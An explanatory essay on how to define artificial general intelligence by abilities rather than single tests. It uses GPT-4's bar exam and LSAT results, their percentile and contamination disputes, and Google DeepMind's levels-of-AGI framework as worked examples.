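# Defining AGI by capabilities rather than by single tests

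## What a definition of AGI can be built on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across most cognitive tasks, unlike a chess program or a translation tool, which does only one thing. Several companies say they aim to build it. People disagree about what would count as AGI. Some define it by a test that a system passes, some by the abilities a system has, and some by its effects on the economy. Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser reported that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

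### Where the term comes from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He meant AI that matches or exceeds the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that now needs a human mind. Such machines could run a mine or a factory, fly an aircraft or plan a battle, and a country that had them could arm itself without being slowed by human fatigue. He added that they need not copy the brain or be conscious.

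The phrase spread from elsewhere. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. The editors passed over "strong AI" partly because the philosopher John Searle had already attached it to a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel liked the new title only moderately, conceding that no real system will ever be totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

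In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, and some researchers felt that their field had become too focused on single tasks. They adopted the term "AGI" to return to the field's original goal, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explained in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024).

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define the term. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has a more demanding definition. Its short briefing *AGI* reserves the word for AI that automates nearly all non-physical work and does it as well as an expert, even on complicated projects that take months. Unlike Gubrud's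 definition, which covered mines and aircraft, METR's leaves out physical work and requires expert-level performance.

### What the definitions count

The oldest approach relies on a test. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed that a judge exchange text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine; the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, and the result barely made the news, Deni Ellis Béchard observed that November in Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. One reason for the muted response appears in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper in which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare nine definitions of AGI. It notes that in practice the test often reveals how easy people are to fool.

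Legg and Goertzel instead defined AGI by its abilities, as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The definition doesn't specify a test, and Morris and colleagues point out that it also leaves open which tasks and which people it refers to.

Other researchers emphasize learning. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes an AGI as a system that can learn to perform as broad a range of tasks as a human can, rather than one built for particular tasks. François Chollet goes further and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Since learning is also an ability, these definitions are still based on abilities, but they give learning more weight than the others.

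OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. Such a definition can refer to work that a system could do or work that it has done, and METR's "automates" can be read either way. Some economic definitions require an actual effect, such as 100 billion dollars in profits or world economic growth of 10 percent. A system might be able to do the work but never produce the effect, because a law forbids its use or customers do not want it. Morris and colleagues therefore prefer to define AGI by potential. They also doubt that economic value covers everything people mean by intelligence, since emotional intelligence and artistic creativity may have no well-defined price.

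### Two meanings of "capability-based"

A definition may be called capability-based because it concerns what a system can do rather than how it works inside. Morris and colleagues make this focus their first principle. In their view, an AGI need not think or understand as humans do, or be conscious, a property for which science has no agreed test in machines. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) take the same position to stay neutral about how a system is built.

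Defining AGI by capability can also mean distinguishing an ability from a score. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, crediting a model with mathematical reasoning, for example, when it does well on a set of mathematics problems. Someone who defines AGI by capability in this sense does not assume that a good score shows the ability.

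Turing's test is based on capabilities in one sense but not in another. Turing set aside the question of whether a machine thinks and asked what it could do in conversation, whatever its inner workings. But his criterion is a single test, which a machine can pass regardless of what else it can do. In the dispute over whether exam scores reflect ability, a capability is what a system can reliably do across the varied tasks that call for one ability. This is still a matter of behaviour. Giving a model enough new equations that differ in the right ways can show whether it can solve equations or has memorised the answers, without anyone examining its inner workings.

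### A driving test and the ability to drive

The public wants to know whether a new driver can drive in rain, at night and in unfamiliar towns. Nobody can watch all of that, so an examiner sits beside the learner for about forty minutes on a few roads near the test centre and marks faults on a sheet. The route, the sheet and the permitted number of faults are an *operationalization* of the ability to drive, meaning the tasks, scoring rules and cut-offs that make it checkable. The result is a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, which here means how much we can infer from a pass about someone's driving in general. A learner who has rehearsed the exact route twenty times may get the same result as one who has never seen it, but their pass is weaker evidence that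 they can drive elsewhere. The corresponding problem in AI is *contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data.

"Drives well" also needs a comparison, which could be with other new drivers, the average motorist or someone who has driven lorries for twenty years. The people chosen for the comparison are the *reference group*, and definitions of AGI tend not to specify it. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) examined the wording that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use and found that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average of all humanity. Some discussions even seem to compare one machine with many people at once.

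*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models. It treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger set that its makers might have asked. One of its examples is a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't show how well it would do with larger numbers, which language models have struggled with. This matters little for human candidates, because someone who can do the harder mathematics can usually multiply larger numbers too. Human exams therefore transfer badly to machines. As Mitchell told *Scientific American*, a machine's score on such a test does not mean it can do what a person with a similar score could do.

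Bean's team had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers presented evidence for construct validity, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. The first figure probably overstates how well the field validates its benchmarks, because it includes papers with weak evidence. In some, the only evidence was a suggestion that the design better captured what users intend. However, a benchmark can be valid even if its paper gives no evidence of validity, and the review does not cover the newest benchmarks.

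### The argument against naming a test

Put together, these points make a general argument for defining AGI by abilities:

1. A test is a sample of an ability. It contains some of the tasks that call for the ability and omits the others.
2. The sample is informative about the omitted tasks only under certain conditions. The questions must be new to the system, they must represent the whole range, and success on them must go together with success elsewhere for this kind of test-taker.
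3. Any of these conditions can fail while the score stays the same.
4. A definition of the form "AGI is whatever scores 90 percent on test T" mentions only the score, so the conditions drop out of it.
5. A system can therefore meet the definition without having the ability that made anyone choose T. Developers who want the title also gain a reason to prepare for T in particular.
6. The definition should therefore name the ability, with test results as evidence that a failed condition can weaken.

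The argument depends largely on how often step 3 happens. If the conditions almost always held, naming the test would do little harm, and countries license drivers this way. The hardest condition to accept for machines is that success on the test goes with success elsewhere. People who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists have studied for more than a century, but an AI system that learned in a quite different way may not show it.

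A defender of tests can answer at step 4 by writing the conditions into the definition. AGI would then be whatever passes a version of T that an independent body wrote after training had ended. Burnell and colleagues ask for much of this in their own evaluations: private questions, several formats, outside auditors, and human volunteers who work under the same conditions as the machine. This improves the definition, but somebody still has to judge whether the new version is a fair version of T, and that requires some idea of the ability that T samples. The definition therefore still depends on that ability.

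A test can still rule systems out. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks for a would-be AGI, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing a bug-free 10,000-line program. Morris and colleagues accept that failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but they see no guarantee that passing all five would be enough.

### The argument for naming one

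A definition of AGI should not be built on an ability that no agreed test can show. If passing a test is "only evidence" of the ability, anyone who dislikes the result can look for a condition that failed, so no result has to settle the matter. With a named test, a critic has to accept the result or admit that they have changed their mind.

The history of AI supports this worry. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue won, and then it mattered much less. The same happened with Go and the Turing test. Béchard cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that people dismiss an ability as mere mechanism once a machine has it, to keep humanity distinct.

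Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives a mathematical form to the demand for something checkable. Let μ be a mix of tasks, that is, a rule for how often each task τ comes up. Let Π(τ, A; B) be the performance of system A on task τ within a budget B of computing power, memory, time and tool use. The generality of A is then its average performance over tasks drawn from the mix:

G(A; B) = E[Π(τ, A; B)], with τ drawn from μ.

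The value depends on μ. A hypothetical system might succeed at 95 percent of routine office tasks but only 20 percent of tasks that require learning an unfamiliar tool. It averages 87.5 percent if nine in ten tasks are routine, and 57.5 percent if half are. With the bar at 80 percent, two people who weight the tasks differently can disagree about whether the system is an AGI without either being mistaken. Majumdar concludes that claims about AGI are undefined, rather than false, when they don't state the tasks, scoring and resources, and that the lack of a shared definition prevents falsifiable claims and encourages people to keep changing the criteria.

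This counts against loose talk of abilities, but it doesn't support any one test, because a benchmark average also describes performance only on that benchmark's tasks. Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can certify AGI both soundly and completely. This limits what can be proved, but testers can still judge from samples, as driving examiners do without such a procedure.

Some of the moved goalposts were corrections, which weakens the complaint about moving them. Deep Blue could beat Kasparov at chess but do nothing else, so chess was a poor proxy for general thinking in machines, and researchers were right to drop it. Other changes have made the goal easier to reach. Mitchell notes that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that robots would go on struggling with physical objects. In Musser's view, AI companies are now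 trying to erase the boundary between machine and human that the field used to keep redrawing.

An honest correction, though, can look the same as an evasion to an outsider. The best way to tell them apart is to check whether the author said in advance what would settle the question. To answer the objection, anyone who defines AGI by abilities must therefore specify, before the results come in, how those abilities will be measured and which reference group they will be compared with.

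The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these abilities can conflict, as in young children, who learn quickly but plan badly. If she is right, no single quantity can be called AGI. A definition could still list the abilities, with each reported separately, but combining them into a total score would need its own justification.

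### What people need the definition for

How exact an operational definition must be depends on its use. Researchers want to compare systems and find their weaknesses. They can accept an imprecise boundary between AGI and other systems, and a list of abilities that changes as they learn more, because misclassifying a system does them little harm.

Forecasters need a question that somebody can settle on a given date. An arbitrary cut-off does little harm if everyone is forecasting the same thing. But if one person is predicting a machine that can do what people typically can, and another is predicting METR's machine expert that works for months, their dates could be years apart even if they don't disagree.

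When a contract makes money depend on whether AGI has been reached, the parties may want opposite answers. Fletcher and Khan point out that the AGI threshold in OpenAI and Microsoft's partnership changes both companies' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay or vagueness. Such a clause needs both a cut-off and someone to apply it. Under the October 2025 agreement, an expert panel must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

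A regulation binds people who never agreed to its wording, so legislators have to decide which systems it covers and who is responsible for them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks it is impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI. METR lists help with biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks among the risks of AGI, and notes that systems that fall short of AGI could pose such risks to a lesser degree. A rule that applied only once a machine matched people at nearly everything would miss those systems. To cover them, legislators need sharp thresholds for particular abilities, and may not need to use the term AGI.

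## GPT-4's bar exam and LSAT scores

When OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, it described the model's abilities largely through exams designed for people. The best-known result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a two-day test that law graduates in many American states must pass to practise. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, at about the 90th percentile of test-takers. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, it scored 163, at about the 88th percentile. The company's previous model, GPT-3.5, scored at about the 10th percentile on the bar exam and about the 40th on the LSAT.

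OpenAI did not say that these results made GPT-4 an AGI, and in its report it described the model as less capable than people in many real-world situations. But its claim that GPT-4 outscored nine in ten people taking the bar exam is the sort of evidence that would count under a test-based definition of AGI. Other researchers have since checked the claim in detail.

Newer models do better on legal exams. In 2023, law professors at the University of Maryland found that GPT-4 performed below average on law school exams. In *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek and his Maryland colleagues graded OpenAI's o3 on their own finals and gave it marks from B to A+. Most doubts about GPT-4's results concern what an exam score can show about a machine, so they apply to o3's marks too.

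### How GPT-4 took the exams

OpenAI's outside collaborators tested GPT-4 on the bar exam and published their methods. Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, explain that half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions on seven areas of law. Six essay questions account for another 120 points, and two performance tests for the remaining 80. In each performance test, the candidate receives a file of documents and a small library of legal materials and has to draft a document that a lawyer might write, such as a memo.

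For the multiple-choice half, the team used an official practice exam of past questions and averaged the results of repeated runs. GPT-4 answered 75.7 percent correctly, compared with about 68 percent for students and 25 percent for guessing. It beat the student average in five of the seven subjects, doing best in contracts (88.1 percent), and fell below it in constitutional law and torts. GPT models had improved quickly since Bommarito and Katz's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022), which found an earlier model trailing human test-takers by about 17 percent.

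The essay questions came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one part of each question at a time because it answered in more detail that way, and they lightly reworded the parts into complete sentences. Two of the researchers, a tenured law professor and a licensed attorney, marked the answers together, comparing them with sample answers published by state bars. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both the essays and the performance tests. Its mistakes included miscalculating how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplying the Rule Against Perpetuities, a difficult part of property law that many students also get wrong.

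This gave 157 points for multiple choice, 84 for the essays and 56 for the performance tests, a total of 297. OpenAI's figure is 298. Either score passes comfortably, since most states that use the exam set the pass mark between 260 and 270.

OpenAI ran the LSAT itself. For each multiple-choice exam, its staff obtained two past or practice papers, used one to adjust the prompts, and ran GPT-4 once on the other for the final score. The prompt contained sample questions with explanations and answers, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. OpenAI says it did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams.

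### The people behind the 90th percentile

A percentile depends on both the score and the reference group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to find out which test-takers GPT-4 had outscored.

OpenAI's report cites score distributions for other exams but none for the bar exam, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, does not publish percentiles. Martínez found one lead, a footnote in an early draft of the Katz paper that mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam, "generally available online". The most prominent such charts come from Illinois, which published them until 2019 for its own, similar exam. The February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

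But most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. Repeaters also score much lower. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July. When Martínez used a July chart instead, GPT-4 fell to about the 68th percentile.

Even the July group includes repeaters, who make up about 23 percent of candidates nationally. No chart covers first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated one. He assumed that their scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which needs only a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Official data give first-timers a mean of 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essays to match that half, so he doubled the figure to get μ = 287.6 for the whole exam. He then worked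 out the standard deviation from the pass rate:

σ = (x − μ) / z

Here x is the pass mark, and z is its distance from the mean in standard deviations, calculated from the observed failure rate by assuming a bell curve. In the resulting table, a score of 270 is at the 31st percentile. On a bell curve that is half a standard deviation below the mean, so σ is about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile.

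To compare GPT-4 with people who could go on to practise law, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270. Of every 100 first-time candidates, 31 drop out and 69 remain. GPT-4 had outscored 62 of the original 100, but 31 of those have gone, so it outscores 31 of the remaining 69, which puts it at the 45th percentile. (The paper's abstract gives the 48th, the value that its table lists for a score of 300.)

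His estimates for the two halves of the exam differ widely:

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and performance tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

If success had meant scoring in the top tenth of bar candidates, the same GPT-4 answers would have met that standard on the February chart but not on the July one.

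The bottom row is an imperfect measure because everyone in that group passed, even the person at the 0th percentile. Martínez notes that candidates have no professional reason to score above the pass mark, so a high rank means less here than on the LSAT, where top scores help people get into selective schools. The 15th percentile for written work is more worrying, because writing is closer to a lawyer's job than answering multiple-choice questions.

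His figures are also estimates. He assumes that first-timers' multiple-choice scores are as spread out as those of all July candidates. For the separate halves, he treats anyone who scored below 135 on one half as having failed the exam, which he admits is implausible because a strong half can make up for a weak one. He expects the resulting errors in the two halves to offset each other. The researchers who first calculated the percentile reject his lower figure, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* The percentile dispute doesn't affect whether GPT-4 passed, because its score of 298 is 28 points above the usual pass mark.

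### How firm the score is

*Caveat Lector* (2024), an analysis of language models in legal practice, objected that GPT-4 had passed only once and that nobody had repeated the experiment. Martínez's work answers this objection for the multiple-choice half of the exam. He ran those questions 50 times, varying the prompt and the randomness of the model's answers, and GPT-4 averaged 75.6 percent, almost exactly the original result.

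Prompts mattered more than this agreement suggests. The model got 70.9 percent right when Martínez just asked it to answer the question, and 79.5 percent when he added sample questions with answers, explanations and a set format. Those results would put it at the 48th and 82nd percentiles on the multiple-choice half among first-time candidates who passed.

Which of these counts as GPT-4's score depends on what someone wants to know. The longer prompt better shows the most the model can do, and human candidates prepare too, often by paying for preparation courses. Someone who just types in a legal question will get something closer to the lower result. A definition of AGI that names a test would also have to specify the prompt.

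The essay scores are less reliable. State examiners use detailed guidelines for each question and train their markers, who first grade 30 anonymous practice essays to make sure they apply the same standard. Katz and colleagues had no such guidelines or training. Their sample answers came from candidates who had passed, but nobody knows what scores those answers received. The two authors also knew they were marking a machine's answers, although outside lawyers who later marked selected answers gave scores at least as high.

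The points also seem to be converted directly from the marks as percentages. A mark of 4.2 out of 6 is 70 percent, and 84 and 56 are 70 percent of the points available for the two written parts. In a real exam, the points for that mark would depend on how other candidates did, because examiners scale the written half to the multiple-choice results.

Small marking errors would have a large effect on the percentile. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4 deserved nine points fewer on the written half, it would drop from the 42nd percentile to the 24th among first-time candidates on that half. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official marking and invite readers to judge the answers for themselves. They also argue that their marks are unlikely to be wrong enough to turn the overall pass into a fail. That is reasonable, since GPT-4 did so well on multiple choice that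 it could have lost many essay points and still passed.

### What a score says about a person

Law schools use the LSAT because it helps them predict how applicants will do in their courses, especially in the first year. Researchers check this by comparing enrolled students' LSAT scores with their later grades. The evidence that the LSAT is valid is therefore a correlation among people, since students with higher scores tend to get better grades.

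The LSAT tests reading and reasoning, not legal knowledge. It predicts law school grades because people who read and reason well tend to have the other abilities a law student needs, such as following a course for a year, learning from a bad grade and remembering in spring what they read in autumn. The test doesn't measure these abilities, and doesn't need to, because nearly every applicant has them to some degree.

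OpenAI states that GPT-4 "does not learn from experience" and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. A student who scores 163 on the LSAT and knows no contract law in September will probably know some by December, but GPT-4 would still know only what it had learned in training, even if it attended the same classes. The studies that link LSAT scores to grades are about students who learn, so we can't use them to interpret a score of 163 for GPT-4.

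GPT-4's below-average results on law school exams are weak evidence that its LSAT score failed to predict its performance. Law students have already been through a selection process, so a person at the 88th percentile of LSAT-takers could also come below average in a strong class. Results from one model also can't confirm or refute a correlation. To find out whether the LSAT predicts legal ability in AI systems, researchers would need LSAT scores for many systems and a separate measure of that ability.

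The bar exam was meant to be only one part of establishing that someone can practise law. Katz and colleagues point out that candidates normally need at least seven years of higher education, including a law degree, and often have to meet further requirements, such as passing a separate exam in professional responsibility. By the time people sit the bar exam, they have shown in other ways that they can meet deadlines, work with others and keep track of a long piece of work. A model can pass the exam without having shown that it can do any of these things.

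A client can safely assume that a newly qualified lawyer will remember the details of their case in six months, even though the bar exam doesn't test this. That assumption is not safe for a language model. The documents for each of the exam's two performance tests came to more than 5,000 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. The public version of ChatGPT could handle only 4,096, so Katz and colleagues had to get a special version from OpenAI before the model could attempt the tests. The length of the documents doesn't prevent human candidates, who have 90 minutes for each test, from attempting them.

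Later models can take in far more text, and developers can give them saved notes to consult. That may solve the client's problem, but a bar exam score can't show whether it has, because a model with good long-term memory could get the same score as a model with none.

The comparison also favours GPT-4 because people take the bar exam without books, while Martínez argues that GPT-4 effectively takes it "open-book", having absorbed so much text in training. This may be an advantage for a client, since lawyers can look things up at work anyway, but it makes the percentile harder to interpret. The exam partly measures how much law people can memorise, and memorising is much easier for a large language model than for a person.

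### Contamination

OpenAI looked for exam questions in GPT-4's training data by taking three random 50-character strings from each question and searching for an exact match, ignoring spaces and symbols. It found none of the bar exam questions and 39 percent of the LSAT questions.

GPT-4 did worse on the LSAT questions that had appeared in its training data. It answered 25 of those 39 correctly (64.1 percent), compared with 51 of the other 61 (83.6 percent). OpenAI estimated a score of 169, at about the 97th percentile, from the unseen questions alone, but it reported the lower score of 163. The seen questions may have been harder, and some of the gap could be chance because there were so few of them. These results show no sign that contamination raised the LSAT score.

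The check had gaps, most of which OpenAI acknowledges. An exact search can miss slightly reworded questions, and popular exams generate many study guides and online discussions. The search also ignored the answers and did not cover the smaller dataset used in the final stage of training. For the bar exam's written half, the dates are stronger evidence against contamination, because the questions are from July 2022 and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. The multiple-choice questions came from earlier exams, so their dates can't rule out contamination.

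*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, shows why the dates of test problems matter. It cites the engineer Horace He, who reported that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, but none of ten recent ones. Someone who tested it only on the older problems would have thought it was excellent at solving easy problems. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on recent Codeforces contests, and it placed below the 5th percentile.

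The Codeforces results show how misleading contamination can be, but they do not show that it affected GPT-4's bar exam score. Contamination is also the easiest of these faults to fix, because examiners can write new questions.

### What the exams leave out

A new exam could still test too few capabilities. The bar exam and the LSAT are almost entirely written tests. The version of GPT-4 that could process images scored only two points higher on the LSAT than the version that couldn't, and the bar exam contained no images. When written-answer questions on other exams included diagrams, OpenAI described them in words, so the answers didn't show whether the model could read diagrams.

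Lawyers also interview clients, watch witnesses and negotiate with people who interrupt them. An exam for humans can leave these skills out, because someone who can write a good memo about a divorce can almost certainly talk to the client and look at a photograph of the house. A system trained mainly on text might write the same memo but be unable to do either.

Adding speech, images and live interviews to the exam would solve only part of the problem, because the written tasks also differ from legal work. Martínez notes that the bar exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. The performance test comes closest to the job, but candidates are given all the law they need and told to put aside what they already know. Practicing lawyers have to find the law themselves and work out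 which questions to answer, and their clients may have left out the most important fact.

Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that professional exams in general give too much weight to subject knowledge and too little to practical skills that are hard to test in a standard way. The 2025 Science News article *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* cites David Rein, a researcher at METR, who said that passing a bar or medical exam gives few guarantees of expert performance in messy, real-world conditions. It also reported that AI models still routinely made things up when asked to write legal briefs. An invented case might lose only a few marks in an otherwise sound exam answer, but it can get a lawyer into serious trouble if it appears in a brief.

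The exam does show that GPT-4 had become much better at telling which rule of evidence applies, a skill a model needs to be of much use to a law firm. Even *Caveat Lector* calls GPT-4's performance unquestionably impressive, because parts of the exam required it to draft memos about complicated legal situations. Katz and colleagues are enthusiastic about AI in law, but they still recommend that a person check GPT-4's work, since it may invent sources or misread facts.

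### Whether one test can stand for many

The best objection to this is statistical. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on others, an exam score could help predict abilities that the exam doesn't test. It then wouldn't matter much that the bar exam only loosely resembles legal work. Among people, for example, a short vocabulary test can give some indication of reasoning ability.

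*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports that people's scores on different mental tests have an average correlation of about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Statisticians can summarise these correlations with a "general factor", a single number for each person that predicts part of their score on every test. This factor usually accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences in test performance.

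To see whether language models show the same pattern, Ilić and Gignac collected public benchmark results for 3,862 of them. Many were near copies of one another, which could have exaggerated the pattern, so the researchers removed similar models until 591 remained. They used 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge, classified with the help of a standard theory of human abilities. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, and the researchers found strong evidence of a general factor. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns. The results were very similar under less strict rules for removing copies, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models.

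In an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, described the results better than one. The two findings are compatible, because abilities can form separate groups and still correlate overall. But if there are three groups, a test of one is an uncertain guide to the other two.

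These findings support part of the case for tests, because the models in these studies that did well on one test often did well on others. A good score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore some evidence that a model will do better than its rivals on other written tests.

Even when models' scores on two tests are perfectly correlated, a model's human-level score on one isn't evidence that it has reached a human level on the other. Suppose three models score 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 10, 20 and 30 on another. The correlation is perfect, but if the average adult scores 50 on both tests, the best model is above the human level on the first and far below it on the second. Adding the same number to every model's score on a test, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation can't show where people would fall on the scale.

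GPT-4's exam results show the same thing. OpenAI found that it did at least as well as GPT-3.5 on nearly every exam, the one exception being a school mathematics contest, which is consistent with a general factor. But its percentile among human test-takers varied widely. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants, but only between the 8th and 22nd on Advanced Placement English Literature, which American students take in high school. If two tests had a correlation of 0.5 in people, someone at the 99th percentile on one would on average be near the 88th on the other. Individuals can fall further from that average, but few people who do so well on a graduate school test would do so badly on a high school one.

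The general factor also covers only abilities that someone has tested. Ilić and Gignac point out that there was no standard test of short-term memory for language models, and none of their 12 tests measures it. Their results are therefore not evidence that a model can remember the facts of a client's case, as a lawyer must.

Training for a particular test could also make a model's score on that test a poorer guide to how it would do on others. OpenAI mixed practice questions from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's training data to improve its mathematical reasoning. GPT-4 then scored 92 percent on GSM-8K's test questions. OpenAI disclosed this and advised readers to treat the score as falling between a fair test of new ability and the result of training for the benchmark. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes training Llama models specifically on bar exam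 questions. The researchers first tested the models without this training to separate its effect from what the models could already do.

Training a model for a particular test may teach it real skills, just as a student who practises past papers also learns some law. But it can raise the model's score on that test without improving its performance elsewhere by as much as past correlations would predict. Those correlations come from models whose developers trained them for other reasons. They might no longer hold if a developer trained a model to pass the bar exam so that it would count as an AGI.

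Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether the models have intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning expertise gained through training. Only tasks unlike anything in a model's training could separate the two, and most exams reuse the same kinds of question every year.

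## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and its list of cognitive abilities

Anyone who rejects exams as a definition of AGI still has to specify which abilities count, how well a system must perform and which people to compare it with. Researchers at Google DeepMind have tried to do this in two papers. In 2023, Morris and colleagues sorted AI systems into levels by how well and how broadly they perform, but did not provide a test. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues listed ten cognitive abilities and proposed a procedure for testing each one. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both papers.

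### Six principles for a definition

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions they compared. Two of them, discussed above, are to judge capabilities rather than inner processes, and potential effects rather than actual ones. Requiring actual effects would also mean that nobody could classify a system without first releasing it, which might be unsafe.

Morris and colleagues also think AGI requires both generality and performance. In 2023, the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss many subjects, work in several languages and learn a task from a few examples. Morris and colleagues agree that breadth is crucial but don't think it is enough. They don't yet count a model as an AGI if it can write code or do mathematics but isn't reliably correct.

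The tasks required for AGI are cognitive. Physical skills make a system more general but aren't required. An AGI also needs metacognitive abilities, which concern its own thinking, such as learning a new skill or recognising when to ask a person for help. It has to be able to learn because no developer can prepare a system for every possible use in advance.

The tasks should also be ones that people value for economic, social or artistic reasons. Psychologists call this *ecological validity*. Drafting a contract for a real client, for example, is more ecologically valid than answering 200 multiple-choice questions about contracts. Choosing such tasks may mean giving up tests that are easy to score automatically.

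The last principle is to define stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint, much as engineers define levels for self-driving cars. These stages put rival definitions on one scale. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter definition to the level at which a system performs as well as the top 1 percent of skilled adults, and Legg's definition to the level of the median skilled adult. Two people using these definitions might therefore agree about everything a system can do but disagree about whether it is an AGI.

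### The grid

The resulting grid has six levels of performance and two columns. One column is for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and the other is for general systems. The examples in the grid are from 2023.

| Level | Cut-off | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculators | Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay |
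| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
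| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | none yet (artificial superintelligence) |

A later version of the paper renames Level 4 "Exceptional". The Level 1 rating for chatbots applies only to the models of 2023. It was an estimate, because Morris and colleagues had no standard set of tasks for testing them. They gave the best language models a higher rating, Competent, for writing short essays and simple code.

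"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question. When the task is writing English, for example, only people who can read and write count. The grid uses this reference group only for Levels 2 to 4, since Level 1 compares systems with unskilled people and Level 5 compares them with everyone. This leaves a gap between Levels 1 and 2, because a system that outperforms 30 percent of skilled adults may be far better than an unskilled person but still fall short of Level 2, Competent.

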